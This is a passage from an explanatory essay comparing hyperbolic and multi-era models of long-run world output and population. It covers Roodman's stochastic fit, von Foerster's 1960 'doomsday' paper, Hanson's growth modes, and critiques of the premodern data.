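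Nobody measured those rewards, so Jones set them to 5% of output in the twentieth century and, for earlier periods, solved for the value that made simulated population match the historical figures. The factor of 245 therefore includes anything that made a given number of people more inventive, such as schools, printing or the scientific method. When population grew more slowly than the model predicted even with no research, he lowered productivity instead, to 68% of normal in the fourteenth century.

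Even so, the exercise shows that causes other than population could have mattered a great deal. The model produces an industrial revolution without any improvement in rewards, but the timing depends heavily on them. When Jones kept rewards at their nineteenth-century level, the industrial revolution came more than 300 years later. A forecaster who knew only the size of the population could have predicted the acceleration but misdated it by centuries.

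### What else moved population

Wars and epidemics can change population a great deal while technology stays the same. China had 115 million people in 1200 and 86 million in 1300, after the Mongol conquests. Applied to those figures, the Malthusian formula would imply a 9% decline in Chinese technology. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population soon afterwards. Kremer accepts that such shocks dominate over short periods but assumes that they average out over long ones. That seems reasonable for temporary shocks, but a lasting change in climate is harder to average out. Garfinkel suspects that climate and human evolution explain most population changes before farming began.

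He also doubts that invention drove most later growth. From his reading, China's growth between about 200 and 1800 owed much to new crops, first quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later plants from the Americas. Farmers also drained marshes and terraced hillsides, and markets expanded. Better machines and farming methods seem to have mattered less.

Whether this is an objection depends on what "technology" means. Roodman answers that economists' *A* covers everything that affects how much a society gets out of its resources, including institutions and culture. A larger population may improve those too, because more societies can try different arrangements and copy the ones that work. Garfinkel isn't convinced that institutions develop by accumulating ideas in this way. On the broad definition, a new rice variety counts as better technology, and population growth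 correctly reflects it. But the variety's arrival in China depended on contact with Champa, so its arrival is weak evidence that a larger population had invented more.

An invention affects total output only in proportion to the share of the economy that uses it. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's post, noted that an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in total output, because most of the economy was farming. The early output record therefore mainly reflects how well people could feed themselves.

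### Could a different parameter remove the acceleration?

Garfinkel's most direct challenge to the model is that, with newer data on one key parameter, it may no longer predict hyperbolic growth. That parameter may well be φ, the effect of existing technology on research. With ψ = 1 and α = 2/3, the scale effect *B* reaches zero when φ is −2. Each doubling of technology would then cut a researcher's percentage contribution to one eighth, and population growth could only just offset that decline.

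Research has become harder in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The implied φ depends on how far technology advanced in the meantime. Chip density doubled about twenty times, a million-fold increase, so an 18-fold rise in researchers implies a φ of about 0.8 and a *B* of 0.93, close to Kremer's simple model. An economy whose research workforce grew by 4% a year while its technology grew steadily by 1% would give a φ of −3 and a *B* of −0.33. Kremer got φ = 0.4 from round modern figures of 2% technology growth and 1% population growth, together with his historical finding that *B* is about 1.

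Land's share matters just as much. If it was one tenth instead of one third, φ would have to fall to −9 before the acceleration disappeared. The objection therefore holds only if φ is strongly negative and land's share is large. It also assumes that the difficulty of modern laboratory research is evidence of how hard it was for farmers to improve their seed, which is far from obvious.

Jones's model produces an industrial revolution only under the same condition, that *B* is positive, which is equivalent to ψ being greater than (1 − α)(1 − φ). His parameter values give a *B* of 0.58.

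Roodman thinks Garfinkel spent too much effort on whether *B* equals 1, since growth accelerates for any value above zero. Roodman estimated *B* from the output record, without assuming values for land's share or the difficulty of research, and got about 0.55.

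## Extrapolating one accelerating curve

A forecaster who has an estimate of the scale effect *B*, such as Roodman's 0.55, can extend the record of output past the present and calculate when it would reach infinity. The equation is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Kremer derived the same equation for population, with *B* = 1 in his simplest model. With *B* = 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, because 2^0.55 is 1.46.

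### Why the curve reaches infinity

The equation is easiest to solve through the quantity *X* = *Y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as output grows. When *B* is 1, *X* is simply 1/*Y*. In calculus notation the growth equation is d*Y*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*^(1+*B*), and the chain rule turns this into

d*X*/d*t* = −*s* × *B*

So *X* falls by the same amount every year. Anything that does this reaches zero on a definite date, and output is infinite when *X* is zero. If *T* is that date and *t* is the present, the solution is

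*Y* = [*s* × *B* × (*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*)

Substituting this back into the growth equation removes the constant *s*:

growth rate = 1 / [*B* × (*T* − *t*)]

If output is growing by 3% a year, the curve reaches infinity in 33 years when *B* is 1, in 61 years when *B* is 0.55, and in 333 years when *B* is 0.1. As *B* approaches zero, the date moves further into the future without limit and the curve approaches an ordinary exponential.

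Adding up doubling times gives the same answer. Each doubling of output multiplies *X* by 2^(−*B*), so each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the last. That factor is 68% for *B* = 0.55 and 50% for *B* = 1. The doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

| Doublings after 2019 | *B* = 0.55 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.0 years | 9.5 years |
| Second | 8.9 years | 4.8 years |
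| Third | 6.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Fourth | 4.1 years | 1.2 years |
| All the rest | 8.9 years | 1.2 years |
| Total | 41 years | 19 years |

The curve therefore reaches infinity in 2060 or 2038, depending on which value of *B* is used. Published work supports both values.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

The best-known extrapolation of this kind is *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They applied the equation to world population and concluded that the population would approach infinity on the date in the title.

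Von Foerster and his students started their case for a rising growth rate from the fact that exponential growth, as Roodman explains, needs no interaction between individuals. If two populations each grow by 1% a year, their total also grows by 1%, whether or not the two ever meet. But individuals do interact. Fruit flies in a jar compete as they become crowded, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster's group thought humans were different, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), because a larger human population cooperates better and can then grow faster still.

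Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Pielke (2026) reports in a retrospective, *Doomsday Friday*, that their curve typically missed the estimates by 7%, and that they calculated population would become infinite in 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. That margin is too wide to identify a particular year, let alone the date they named, Friday 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday.

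Fitting such a curve was hard in 1960, and Roodman suspects that the date was chosen first, by some rougher method. For any given *T*, the logarithm of population plotted against the logarithm of the years remaining forms a straight line, and ordinary least squares can find its slope. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best-fitting exponent *B* was about 1. The curve is then roughly 185 billion people divided by the number of years left.

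The table compares the curve with what happened. Pielke calculated the curve's populations, and its growth rates are 1 divided by the years left. The actual figures up to 2019 come from Roodman's series, and the last one is a United Nations estimate.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% (1960s average) |
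| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.6 billion (2019) | 14.6% | 1.1% (2019) |
| 2026 | over 200 billion | 8.3 billion | over 100% | – |

The forecast did well for three decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) covers the economist Javier Birchenall's look back at the paper in *Science*. He found that the forecast beat conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Willms, population was still slightly ahead of the curve at the halfway point. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that population began to fall behind it around 1993.

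Population growth fell below the curve's rate much earlier, in about 1974 in Roodman's series. It had peaked at 2.1% in 1968 on his figures, or in the early 1960s according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Popular Science interviewed. Population itself stayed above the curve for almost another twenty years because it had built up a lead while growth was unusually fast, so anyone who checked the forecast only against total population would have seen no shortfall until the 1990s.

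The UN now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, which implies average growth of roughly 0.4% a year until then. Von Foerster and his students had proposed avoiding their doomsday by halving the birth rate, with a "peoplo-stat" to hold population constant. They mentioned taxes on large families as one option. SciTechDaily reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Coercive programmes such as China's one-child policy contributed to that fall, but Pielke attributes most of it to families choosing to have fewer children as incomes rose and schooling and city life spread.

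It is unclear how seriously the authors meant the date. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) recounts that the article became a sensation in newspapers around the world. Critics wrote to *Science* to call it absurd, and von Foerster defended it without ever admitting to a joke. He had trained as a magician, and his papers show that he once wrote a withering reply to a letter that turned out to be a joke itself. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster plainly didn't expect the doomsday to happen and thought that social, biological or ecological limits would intervene. Pielke reads the paper as a conditional claim that population would approach infinity in 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Read that way, the paper correctly showed that the trend could not last another century, but it gave no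 indication that the trend was about to end.

Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook features of his own time for permanent ones. He adds that an observer in 200 BC who extrapolated from earlier trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The figures that Roodman takes from McEvedy and Jones imply an even larger error. They show 50 million people in 1000 BC and 150 million in 200 BC, and a curve with *B* = 1 through those points reaches infinity in about AD 200. The actual population that year was about 190 million, and it was no larger in 500. The early figures are weak, but if they are even roughly right, extrapolating the curve would have failed in 200 BC as it did in 1960.

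In a recent refit, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that population at first grew exponentially, multiplying by about 2.7 every 3,000 years. Growth then gradually became superexponential, but it followed the hyperbolic curve only from about 1700. The refitted curve reaches infinity in 2030. On this account, von Foerster's equation described only about the last 260 years of growth before he published it.

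### Adding shocks and depreciation

Population growth has slowed a great deal since 1960, but output growth has slowed less. Roodman therefore applied the hyperbolic equation to output, and he added two things that von Foerster had left out. One is depreciation, because people forget skills and tools wear out. The other is chance. His equation is

d*Y* = (*s* × *Y*^(1+*B*) + *δ* × *Y*) d*t* + *σ* × √(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

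Here d*Y* is the change in output over a very short time d*t*. The term with *s* is the hyperbolic growth from before. The constant *δ* is negative if output would shrink without new investment. The last term is the shock: d*W* is a random number that averages zero, and *σ* sets how large the shocks are. Dividing everything by *Y* gives the growth rate in words:

growth rate = hyperbolic growth + depreciation + a random shock whose typical size rises with *Y*^(*B*/2)

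Roodman adapted the equation from financial models of share prices and interest rates. He chose the form of the shock term mainly because it makes the equation solvable. He warns that this rigid form may misstate how random economic history has been.

Von Foerster and his students fitted one smooth curve to the population estimates, so they treated a plague as a temporary departure that didn't affect the later path. In Roodman's model, a shock such as a plague reduces output, which slows later growth and delays the date when output becomes infinite. He simulated twenty alternative histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BC. Output reached infinity by 3000 BC in one of them, but in others it still had not done so by AD 5000.

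Roodman estimated the four constants (*s*, *B*, *δ* and *σ*) by maximum likelihood. Given output at one date, the model assigns a probability to every possible level of output at the next. He looked for the constants that make the observed sequence most probable, giving less weight to the uncertain early figures. His preferred data consist of 36 figures for world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, which give 35 steps between dates.

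He estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so zero and one are both far outside the margin of error. A formal test also rejects constant exponential growth. He estimates depreciation at 0.003% a year, but the standard error is about four times as large, so the estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

When the model starts from output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of its possible futures. This median date has a standard error of 8 years. The fitted model puts the probability of never reaching infinity at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity possible without making it inevitable. That probability holds only if the equation is right and will stay right. On the smooth curve Roodman draws towards 2047, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, in 1990 dollars.

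He completed the paper in June 2020 and posted it on arXiv, a server for research papers, in May 2026.

### How much the date depends on the data

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the output series. They start at different dates, and after 1950 they contain either a figure for every year or roughly one per decade. The last column shows what the growth formula gives for each result.

| Data | *B* | Median date of infinity | Implied growth in 2019 |
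|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.7% |
| From 1 million BC, every decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7.2% |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.3% |
| From 10,000 BC, every decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 6.5% |

He mildly prefers the last version because it leaves out the period before language, when inventions may have spread no faster than the descendants of their inventors. He also worries about yearly figures because booms and slumps tend to reverse. In a model that doesn't account for this, the slump after a boom can look like evidence that a larger economy grows more slowly, which lowers the estimate of *B*.

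That is a reasonable concern, but the choice moves the median date by 26 years, more than three times the standard error of 8 years. If the model were correct, adding yearly figures would make the estimates more precise without changing them much. The standard error also takes the equation and the choice of data as given, so it understates the real uncertainty.

Errors in the ancient figures seem to matter less, at least if they all run in the same direction. Roodman lowered each figure by a factor based on its error band, which cut output in 10,000 BC by almost two thirds and recent output by 1%. This moved the median date to 2050, while raising the figures in the same way gave 2043.

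Recent data have a bigger effect. When Roodman stopped his series in 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, 31 years away. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, still 28 years away from 2019. With De Long's series, also stopped in 2000, the median date was 2022, which has already passed.

The model gives very different dates for other measures of human progress. For population alone, *B* is 0.56, close to the figure for output, but the median date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The later date does not fix von Foerster's forecast. The estimates imply population growth of a little over 1% in 2019, which is about right, but well under 1% in the 1960s, when it was actually 2%. They also imply that growth will now rise, whereas the UN expects it to fall.

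Roodman's fits to income per person fail. He tried average world income and average income in France, which he used to represent the leading economies. When he started the fitted models in 10,000 BC, the typical simulated path reached infinity before 6600 BC in both cases. A single equation can't easily produce both thousands of years of nearly flat income and a take-off within a few centuries. Theory also gives a reason for the failure, since a society can invest part of its total output in producing more output but doesn't invest income per person in the same way. The curve therefore works best for total output and worst for income per person, which is the measure most people would associate with better technology.

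### Where output departs from the curve

The simplest check is to compare growth rates. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, infinity in 2047 implies that growth in 2019 was

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 0.065

or about 6.5% a year. In Roodman's series, output actually grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of 3.6% a year from 2010. The gap has since widened. By 2026 the curve has only 21 years left, so growth should be 8.7%, while the IMF expects 3.1%.

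All four versions of the data imply growth above the actual rate. Even the 41 years calculated earlier from the last doubling is too short, because that calculation assumes growth accelerated from 3.0% in 2000 to 4.4% in 2019, but growth slowed slightly over that period. Starting from the actual growth rate of 2.9% and keeping *B* at 0.55 gives 64 years, or a date of 2083. The same estimate of *B* can therefore give 2047, 2060 or 2083, depending on whether the forecaster matches the whole curve, the last doubling or the latest year's growth.

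These discrepancies are hard to see on a chart of output. Roodman plots the series on logarithmic scales, with the horizontal axis showing the years left until 2047, and the points lie close to a straight line. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as ripples. In 2019, the line is at roughly $80 trillion and actual output was $73.6 trillion, so the curve is only about 8% too high even though its growth rate is more than twice the actual one. In 2000, output was still above the line, at $36.8 trillion compared with about $31 trillion. Similarly, population growth slowed years before population fell below its doomsday curve.

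In his own test of fit, Roodman calculated where actual output at each date fell in the range his model predicted from the previous date. A figure at the 90th percentile, for example, is higher than 90% of the model's predicted outcomes. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one should not help predict the next.

His preferred fit passes the first requirement, though he suspects this is only because 35 steps are too few to detect a problem. It fails the second because high percentiles follow one another in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and the percentiles fall at every step from 1960 onwards. The fits that use yearly data fail both requirements.

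He then made the test harder by fitting the model only to data from before each date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted range. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data by then included the start of the industrial revolution. All the figures since 1990 were low in the predicted range. A century of growth well above expectations followed by several decades below them is hard to describe as a series of independent random shocks. Robin Hanson's rival model treats such changes as the start of new growth eras.

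The model also allows such large shocks that slow growth counts less against it than it should. With Roodman's estimates, a typical shock to a year's growth was about half a percentage point in 10,000 BC and about 10 percentage points in 2019. Actual growth has been far steadier, ranging from −0.7% to 7.3% a year in his series between 1950 and 2019. On the curve to 2047, output should have risen by 66% between 2010 and 2019. It rose by only 37%, but that shortfall is less than one standard deviation of the shocks that the model allows over nine years.

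In the model's favour, when Roodman ran 10,000 simulations from 10,000 BC, actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. He calls the model the best statistical description of world output he has seen. But he had chosen its constants to match that same history, and the simulated histories differ from one another by thousands of years. Staying near the middle of so wide a range is weaker evidence for the model than predicting the next century from the last one would be. The model fits the fact that growth was much faster when output was large than when it was small. It is much less reliable on how fast growth should be at any particular time, which a dated forecast needs.

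### What an infinity could mean

Nobody in this debate expects output to become infinite. A common interpretation, which Roodman takes from the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, is that an infinity shows a model has been extrapolated too far, to a point where something that could safely be left out before has become important. Johansen and Sornette write that singularities don't exist in reality "but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

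The population forecast is the only one old enough to check, and it partly supports this. Population growth did leave its curve, but in the 1960s, about sixty years before the forecast date. If output behaves similarly, 2047 is at best the latest date by which its growth must leave the curve. It may have done so already, and the slow growth since 1960 is some evidence that it has. Roodman doesn't think this settles the matter, because earlier slowdowns ended and he thinks it is too easy to declare a permanent break whenever the data depart from a long pattern.

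Roodman notes that his model treats growth as continuous, as if every new idea spread instantly and every profit were reinvested at once. That may be harmless when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Calculating output in separate steps of time would keep it from becoming infinite, but it would still grow explosively. He thinks enormous growth is conceivable, most plausibly through AI that could make and carry out plans as well as people do.

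His model also assumes that people invest in the same fixed way whatever happens. In reality, they would adjust their investment as growth sped up, and might start before then. Growth is also physically limited, because all production needs a flow of usable energy, and the supply from the sun and the earth's interior is finite.

To see what a physical limit might do, Roodman built a simulated economy from technology, capital, population, education and natural resources. When he held resources constant, output still exploded around the simulated year 1800. He then let resources renew by 0.1% a year and let production deplete them. The slow build-up of resources made output take off about a thousand years earlier. But as output accelerated, production consumed resources faster than they could recover, and output fell to zero.

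The simulation starts from invented values, so its results are not evidence of how likely a collapse is. But it shows that feedback strong enough to produce an explosion can produce a crash instead. Small differences in the starting values can also change the outcome. In the version with constant resources, Roodman set the initial stocks of technology, capital and education at 0.03117, and the economy took off. When he lowered them by about 0.3%, to 0.03107, the economy decayed and never recovered.

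This is why Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that growth is unstable and could explode or collapse, not as a date for either outcome. He hopes the collapse is unrealistic, mainly because people would respond as resources ran short. Such responses could also keep growth well short of an explosion. Von Foerster's equation did not account for parents deciding to have fewer children, and those decisions are the main reason the population explosion it predicted for 13 November 2026 did not happen.

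## Separate growth eras or one continuous curve

Roodman's curve erred in the same direction for decades at a time, which could mean that growth doesn't follow a single curve. World history may instead consist of a few eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate, and rare jumps between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such a model to the output record and used it to forecast the next jump. He revised the paper several times, and the figures below come from the May 2000 version unless otherwise noted.

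### Output as a sum of exponentials

Hanson treats each era as a separate economy that grows at a constant rate, and world output as their total:

*Y* = *c*₁ × 2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *c*₂ × 2^(*t*/*T*₂) + …

Each *T* is an economy's doubling time, and each *c* is its size in year 0. The total's growth rate is the average of the separate growth rates, weighted by size, so a small, fast economy hardly affects it at first. Suppose an old economy produces 1,000 units and grows by 0.1% a year, while a new one produces 1 unit and grows by 5%. After 70 years, total growth is 0.2%. The new economy overtakes the old one after about 145 years, when total growth is 2.6%. After another 70 years, total growth is 4.8%. On a chart covering thousands of years, this rise in growth would look like a sudden jump, although each economy's growth rate stayed constant.

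Hanson fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, most of them from De Long's preferred series. For the period before 10,000 BC, he replaced Deevey's population figures with two newer ones, 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

A sum of four exponentials fit the gross world product data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. In the four-term fit, the hunting term doubled every 230,000 years, the farming term every 860 years, and the industry term every 15 years. The remaining term doubled every 58 years and was the largest from 1730 until industry overtook it in 1903. Hanson found it hard to match this term with any real era. It seemed to be there only because the world moved from farming to industry more gradually than a simple sum allows.

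### How sharply one era replaces another

He therefore tried a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It combines an old economy *x* and a new economy *y* as

*Y* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, *Y* is the sum of the two economies. When *a* is very large, *Y* is nearly equal to the larger economy, so growth switches abruptly from the old rate to the new one. When *a* is close to zero, the change is very gradual. The growth rate of *Y* is still a weighted average of the two growth rates, but the weights are now proportional to *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. With *a* = 0.1, doubling the new economy relative to the old one raises its relative weight by only 7%.

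Hanson interprets the exponent as a measure of how the two ways of life interact. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so farming should have replaced hunting abruptly. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology was often useful on farms, so the shift to industry should have been smoother. The fitted exponents are consistent with both expectations.

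| Era | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings of output it brought | Exponent *a* of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

For the era before hunting, when there was no economy, Hanson uses the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years after animals became common in the fossil record.

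This version misses the data by 1.7% on average. It has eight adjustable numbers, as many as the sum of four exponentials, and doesn't include the mysterious 58-year era. Hanson preferred it. But its date for the dominance of industry is odd, because most people would say that industry took over from farming in the nineteenth century. Hanson accepts that, on this fit, much of the present non-farming economy must count as part of the old era.

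The date follows from the very low exponent. If industry and farming simply added together, industry's weight in the growth rate would rise from 10% to 90% in about 40 years. With an exponent of 0.094, that rise takes about 430 years, from around 1805 to 2235. The fitted values imply the following growth rates.

| Year | Weight of industry | Implied growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.5% | 0.13% |
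| 1700 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 9% | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 23% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 45% | 5.1% |
| 2026 | 52% | 5.9% |
| 2100 | 69% | 8.0% |

Hanson's preferred model of separate eras describes the last five centuries as continuous acceleration. It differs from a hyperbola mainly in that growth later levels off at about 12% a year instead of rising without limit.

It also predicts too much growth today, giving 5.9% for 2026 when the IMF expects 3.1%. Part of the gap arises because De Long's preferred series includes his fourfold adjustment for new goods. But that adjustment adds an average of only 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800, which would raise the IMF's figure to 3.8%. The sum of four exponentials is somewhat closer, at 4.7%. The slowdown since the 1960s is therefore a problem for Hanson's fitted models too, though a smaller one than for the hyperbola.

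### Projecting the next era

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that past transitions were drawn from a fixed distribution. If earlier eras were roughly 150, 250 and 140 times as fast as their predecessors, the next might outpace industry by one of the same factors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year.

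He dates the transition in a similar way. Farming dominated for 7.6 of its own doublings and hunting for 8.9. If industry lasts as many doublings from 2020, at 6.3 years each, the next era arrives in 2067 or 2075. Brain growth lasted about 16 doublings, which gives 2120. Alternatively, he counts how much each era added to total output, including growth before it became dominant. The table shows how much the choice of method matters.

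| Model | What Hanson counts | Sample dates for the next era | Sample doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES, three eras | Doublings while an era dominates | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3, 2.1, 2.3 weeks |
| CES, three eras | Doublings added to total output | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3, 2.1, 2.3 weeks |
| Sum of four exponentials | Doublings added to total output | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 4 years |

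Three of the ten dates had already passed when he wrote. He concluded that a transition was likely within the next century if the pattern holds and faster growth is physically possible.

Hanson also calculated what such a transition might look like if it were as gradual, relative to its speed, as the industrial one. In his example, anyone who watched only world output would have very little warning. The new era raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040. Its first noticeable effect comes in 2041, when it raises the rate by 6%, for instance from 5% to 5.3%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

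Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the paper. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list in June 1998, he expected a transition within about 50 years to a new growth era, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he was writing of a doubling time of weeks. In December 2000 he put it at days, but wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" such an era within a century.

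### How far three transitions can support a forecast

The preferred forecast uses only three speed-ups. Two are transitions between human economies, and the other compares human output with the size of animal brains. The close agreement between doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks is therefore a poor measure of the forecast's uncertainty. Hanson's two models fit history almost equally well, yet their doubling times for the next era range from 1.3 weeks to 4 years, a factor of about 160.

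The estimate of a doubling time in weeks also depends on a growth rate that nobody has observed. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, and recent doublings have taken about 20. If 20 years is the doubling time of the industrial era, the industrial economy grew only about 45 times as fast as the farming economy. Dividing 20 years by that factor, or by either of the two earlier ones, gives a next doubling time of between one and five months. Growth would still be much faster than today, but the doubling time would be several times longer than Hanson's preferred estimate.

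The evidence for a steady hunting era is especially thin. It consists of the two population figures Hanson inserted and the usual 4 million for 10,000 BC. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, and Hanson's other figure, half a million people in 750,000 BC, is consistent with that rate. But that figure comes from Weiss, and Roodman recalculated it as 9.65 million. With the corrected number, population would have fallen by more than half over the next 740,000 years, and no constant growth rate would describe the period.

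Hanson tested his method by fitting both models to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and in his data it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth, because it estimated that industry would become dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was still 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. He concluded that the method predicts growth speeds better than dates.

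That test starts when industry was already growing fast, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen its arrival. A forecaster in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for hunting and farming could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by the two earlier speed-ups. This gives a doubling time of 3.7 or 6.0 years for the next era, close to the 6.3 years in Hanson's own model. But 8.9 doublings of farming from 4856 BC would end around AD 3235, about twelve centuries too late.

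The sum-of-exponentials model also lacks a mechanism. Roodman points out that, taken literally, it implies that every economic revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors and just took time to reach a measurable size. In the year 1, the model's industrial economy was 127 doublings smaller than in 1903, or less than 10^−38 of its 1903 size, which is far below the output of one person.

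Hanson suggests a more plausible reading, in which a new way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version of this idea, a larger economy produces more attempts to find a new way of growing, so discovery becomes more likely as output rises. He also looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the world economy sped up. One candidate was the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when output still took around a century to double. He takes this as weak evidence that networks of specialists sharing knowledge caused the speedup.

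### Garfinkel's audit of the early data

Hanson and Kremer both largely accepted the existing premodern figures. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel asked whether those figures can reveal any pattern. He tested the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. His alternative was a single transition around the industrial revolution.

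Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all appear to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. In a comparison of six population datasets, Newberry notes that the main series in McEvedy and Jones's atlas begins only in 400 BC. All six datasets rest on what Newberry calls educated guesswork.

Garfinkel then analysed the figures as if they were reliable. Using data from 10,000 BC to 1700, he estimated the scale effect *B* at between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero (exponential growth) but not one (strict proportionality). As he added later data, *B* did not become clearly positive until about 1750. From 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, an exponential also fitted better than a hyperbola with *B* = 1.

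This is weak evidence for exponential growth. A *B* of 0.4 is well inside Garfinkel's range, and it would raise the growth rate by about a third with every doubling of population. When he gave longer periods more weight, *B* became clearly positive for most of the record, but mainly because of the growth figure for 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that figure, the result disappeared. The data are also partly circular, because McEvedy and Jones chose their world population for the year 1 to fit an exponential curve. Garfinkel gives these results little weight.

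Garfinkel put somewhat more trust in archaeological data. Researchers can date charcoal, bones and other remains by measuring their radioactive carbon, and count how many come from each period. More remains should mean more people, after a correction for older material lost to decay or later activity. Most of the resulting regional population series show a large burst of growth, which researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming, and many then show a long period of flat or falling population. Growth during the millennia that contain the bursts is comparable to the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. Garfinkel therefore considered the series weak evidence against steady acceleration.

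He judged this from published graphs and summary statistics, without doing a statistical analysis, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are practically useless for this question. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied at length to the post, trusted the data less. Changes in how people live also change what they leave behind, so a rise in the number of remains need not mean a rise in population.

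Garfinkel had also hoped to use genetic data. A commenter objected that genetic methods estimate effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can shrink while the number of people grows, for example when one tribe replaces another. Garfinkel mostly agreed. The same objection probably applies to Hanson's figure of 10,000 people in 2 million BC, which also comes from genetic evidence.

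### If the population in the year 1 was 50% higher

Christiano accepted Garfinkel's main point about the data and identified the population in the year 1 as the most important number. The usual figures show faster growth after that year than before it, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in that year's population could remove the difference. The table below shows the effect of changing only the figure for the year 1, while keeping the usual figures of 4 million people for 10,000 BC, 265 million for 1000 and 425 million for 1500.

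| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1000 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (1.5 times smaller) | 2,070 years | 815 years | 790 years |
| 170 million (usual figure) | 1,850 years | 1,560 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million (1.5 times larger) | 1,670 years | 18,000 years | 2,040 years |

With the lowest figure, growth in the first millennium was two and a half times as fast as before. With the highest, it was less than a tenth as fast as before, and even the average growth up to 1500 was slightly slower. The error hardly changes the doubling time for the earlier period, because it is spread over ten thousand years and more than four doublings, but it is about as large as the growth in the first millennium.

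An error of this size is quite possible. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though they start from surviving census figures. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty. Regional errors may partly cancel in a world total, but HYDE's central estimate of 232 million for the year 1 is already most of the way to the highest figure in the table.

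### Does poor data favour separate eras?

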